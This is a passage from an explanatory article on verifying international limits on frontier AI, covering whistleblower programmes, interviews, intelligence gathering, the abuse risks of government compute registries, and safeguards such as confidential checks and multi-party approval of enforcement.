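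Their main argument is that many people would know about a secret site. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google's on its first Gemini models lists 1,254. These lists probably leave out many others who would know about one, such as builders, maintenance staff, suppliers and accountants. Cheating on the technical checks would require still more accomplices, for instance to tamper with chips or forge training records.

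Other proposals rely less on people. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals, of which five protect whistleblowers and only four use interviews or human sources.

#### Whistleblower programmes

Baker and colleagues want more than a telephone hotline, because a state could watch its employees' screens or block their messages. Under their plan, the operator regularly sends many relevant employees to a building that the verifier controls. All visits last the same amount of time, so the operator cannot tell who reported something.

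During a visit, an employee can compare the operator's declarations with what they know of the work. The employee reads them on a dedicated computer, in a room where representatives of both sides are present but cannot see the screen. The operator therefore does not learn what the employee looked at, and the verifier does not see the confidential declarations. The two sides agree beforehand on what employees may disclose. The verifier could pay for reports that turn out to be true, and possibly offer asylum.

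Rewards for whistleblowers have a good record in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, awarded them about $600 million in 2023. Awards are 10–30% of the fines that the tips helped to collect, so those fines came to at least $2 billion.

The plan is much less certain to work against a government. It needs the operator's cooperation, and an employee who reveals a classified programme usually commits a serious crime. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear site near Dimona, gave photographs and details to a British newspaper, and outside experts used them to revise their estimates of Israel's arsenal. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. One person's evidence can be enough to reveal a state secret, but few people will risk such punishment.

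#### Interviews

Interviews may expose a lie even if no one is willing to inform, because people who have agreed to lie may struggle to keep their stories consistent. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list to protect trade secrets. They note that reliable lie detectors would help but do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse the technology.

Governments can prepare staff for interviews or sit in on them. When UN weapons inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, many scientists refused to speak to them without an official or a tape recorder present. An agreement would have to guarantee private interviews and give inspectors a way to check that they were meeting the right people.

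#### National intelligence

Spying is the only one of the three that would work without an agreement, because it needs no permission from the government under suspicion. It has a precedent in nuclear verification, where the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that agencies begin with the people and organisations most likely to run a secret project, then use informants, intercepted communications and financial records, which might reveal chip rentals or hiring. Agencies could also pose as a covert project to catch researchers willing to join it or companies willing to rent it chips. But according to the paper, AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres leave much physical trace, and the research needs relatively few chips.

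The paper bases its historical comparison on a 2004 British official review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. The review credited intelligence with helping to expose the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. It also found that some of Britain's human sources on Iraq's weapons were unreliable, but by then Britain had already gone to war. Agencies rarely publish their evidence, so other countries would find it hard to tell accurate intelligence from mistakes. Baker and colleagues answer that a third country could trust the United States to watch China and China to watch the United States, since each has good reason to catch the other. That is reasonable as long as the two remain rivals, though a rival also has a motive to exaggerate.

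#### Small teams

All three methods become weaker if a project needs fewer people. A government could give the work to a small group, vet its members carefully, watch them and tell each one only part of the plan. If AI agents did the engineering, the project would need even fewer people. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would remain, such as leaders and those who build and maintain data centers. They also suggest requiring the AI agents to report violations and refuse to help with them, although someone could remove that behaviour.

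Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or advanced chip-making, to confirm that they are not working on a covert national project. That might work, but it would mean monitoring people for what they know rather than for anything they have done.

For classified government work, these methods are still often the only ones that could reveal a model's purpose. For example, the engineer who connected a model to a database knows whose messages it is reading, which satellite images cannot show.

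### A record that gives its holder power

A complete record of large-scale compute would help a government abuse its position even if every entry were accurate. The government could see which company was preparing a large training run, which university worked with a foreign partner and which opposition party had rented chips. If it could also withhold licences or switch off chips, it could act on this information.

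Governments have tried to build access into hardware before. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let government agencies listen once they had established their authority to do so. The government dropped the plan after companies and civil liberties groups objected and a researcher found a flaw in the design. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites the Clipper chip as a precedent for concern about AI chips.

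In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted chip exports to most of the world and offered exemptions to companies that met its conditions. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), this gave the Commerce Department significant leverage to make data center companies track and regularly report where they had deployed advanced chips and closed models. The rule also required cloud companies to plan how to limit Chinese equipment in their data centers and supply chains. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply, but it shows how easily a government can add demands to a licence that companies need.

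The government that keeps the record may also have a financial interest in what it shows. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in August 2025, and Intel competes with some of the companies whose sales a registry would list.

Foreign spies would also want the record, and a central database would share any weaknesses in the government's own computers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation of how the United States might run a national AI project, warns that American data centers rely on Chinese-made components, many of which an adversary could compromise. Lawfare reports that the Commerce Department drafted restrictions on Chinese equipment in data centers, but the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonizing Beijing.

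*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* adds that governments consider it particularly important to keep information about their own AI secret, especially military AI. They are therefore likely to exempt themselves, which would leave citizens with a system in which the state monitors everyone's compute except its own.

### Guardrails and the doubts about them

#### Watching only large users

Baker and colleagues would check only large-scale work, which leaves out nearly every business and university.

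Scher and colleagues would go much further, banning training runs above 10^24 operations, monitoring those above 10^22, and prohibiting groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 and could reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days at 40% utilisation, so the rules would affect many laboratories and small companies. They accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse and of leaks, but think the world's present course carries a greater risk of both authoritarianism and extinction. Someone who considers extinction from AI unlikely therefore has much less reason to accept their terms.

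Even a narrow rule may expand over time. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, a government that wanted to keep covering that capability would have to record more and more small users.

#### Keeping the data confidential

An operator could let an agreed program examine the raw data on secured machines that release only a short result, such as "compliant", instead of giving the data to a government. Baker and colleagues propose using monitoring devices with open designs, keeping them off the internet, letting both sides inspect them and taking random samples apart.

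Engineers have not yet built most of the tools for checking governments' statements with compute accounting. These checks also depend on each side being able to protect its own interests. Two rival states can do that, but a company cannot do the same against its own government, which can seize its machines with a warrant.

#### Requiring several approvals

One body can detect violations while another punishes them. The IAEA reports violations and leaves the response to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, especially where the monitoring equipment can also disable chips. They also describe a weaker design in which the operator's own machines issue the licences that keep its chips running, and the verifier can see every licence but cannot refuse one.

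Multiple approvals protect people only if the parties are independent. Three ministries of the same government would not be independent, and close allies might approve one another's requests. During a war or a panic, every party might agree to something it would have rejected a year earlier.

Courts and legislatures could hold some of the keys. They could also keep dated copies of the registry, or the registry's keeper could publish a hash of it every month, so a government could not quietly change old entries. But these measures would not reveal chips the government had never entered.
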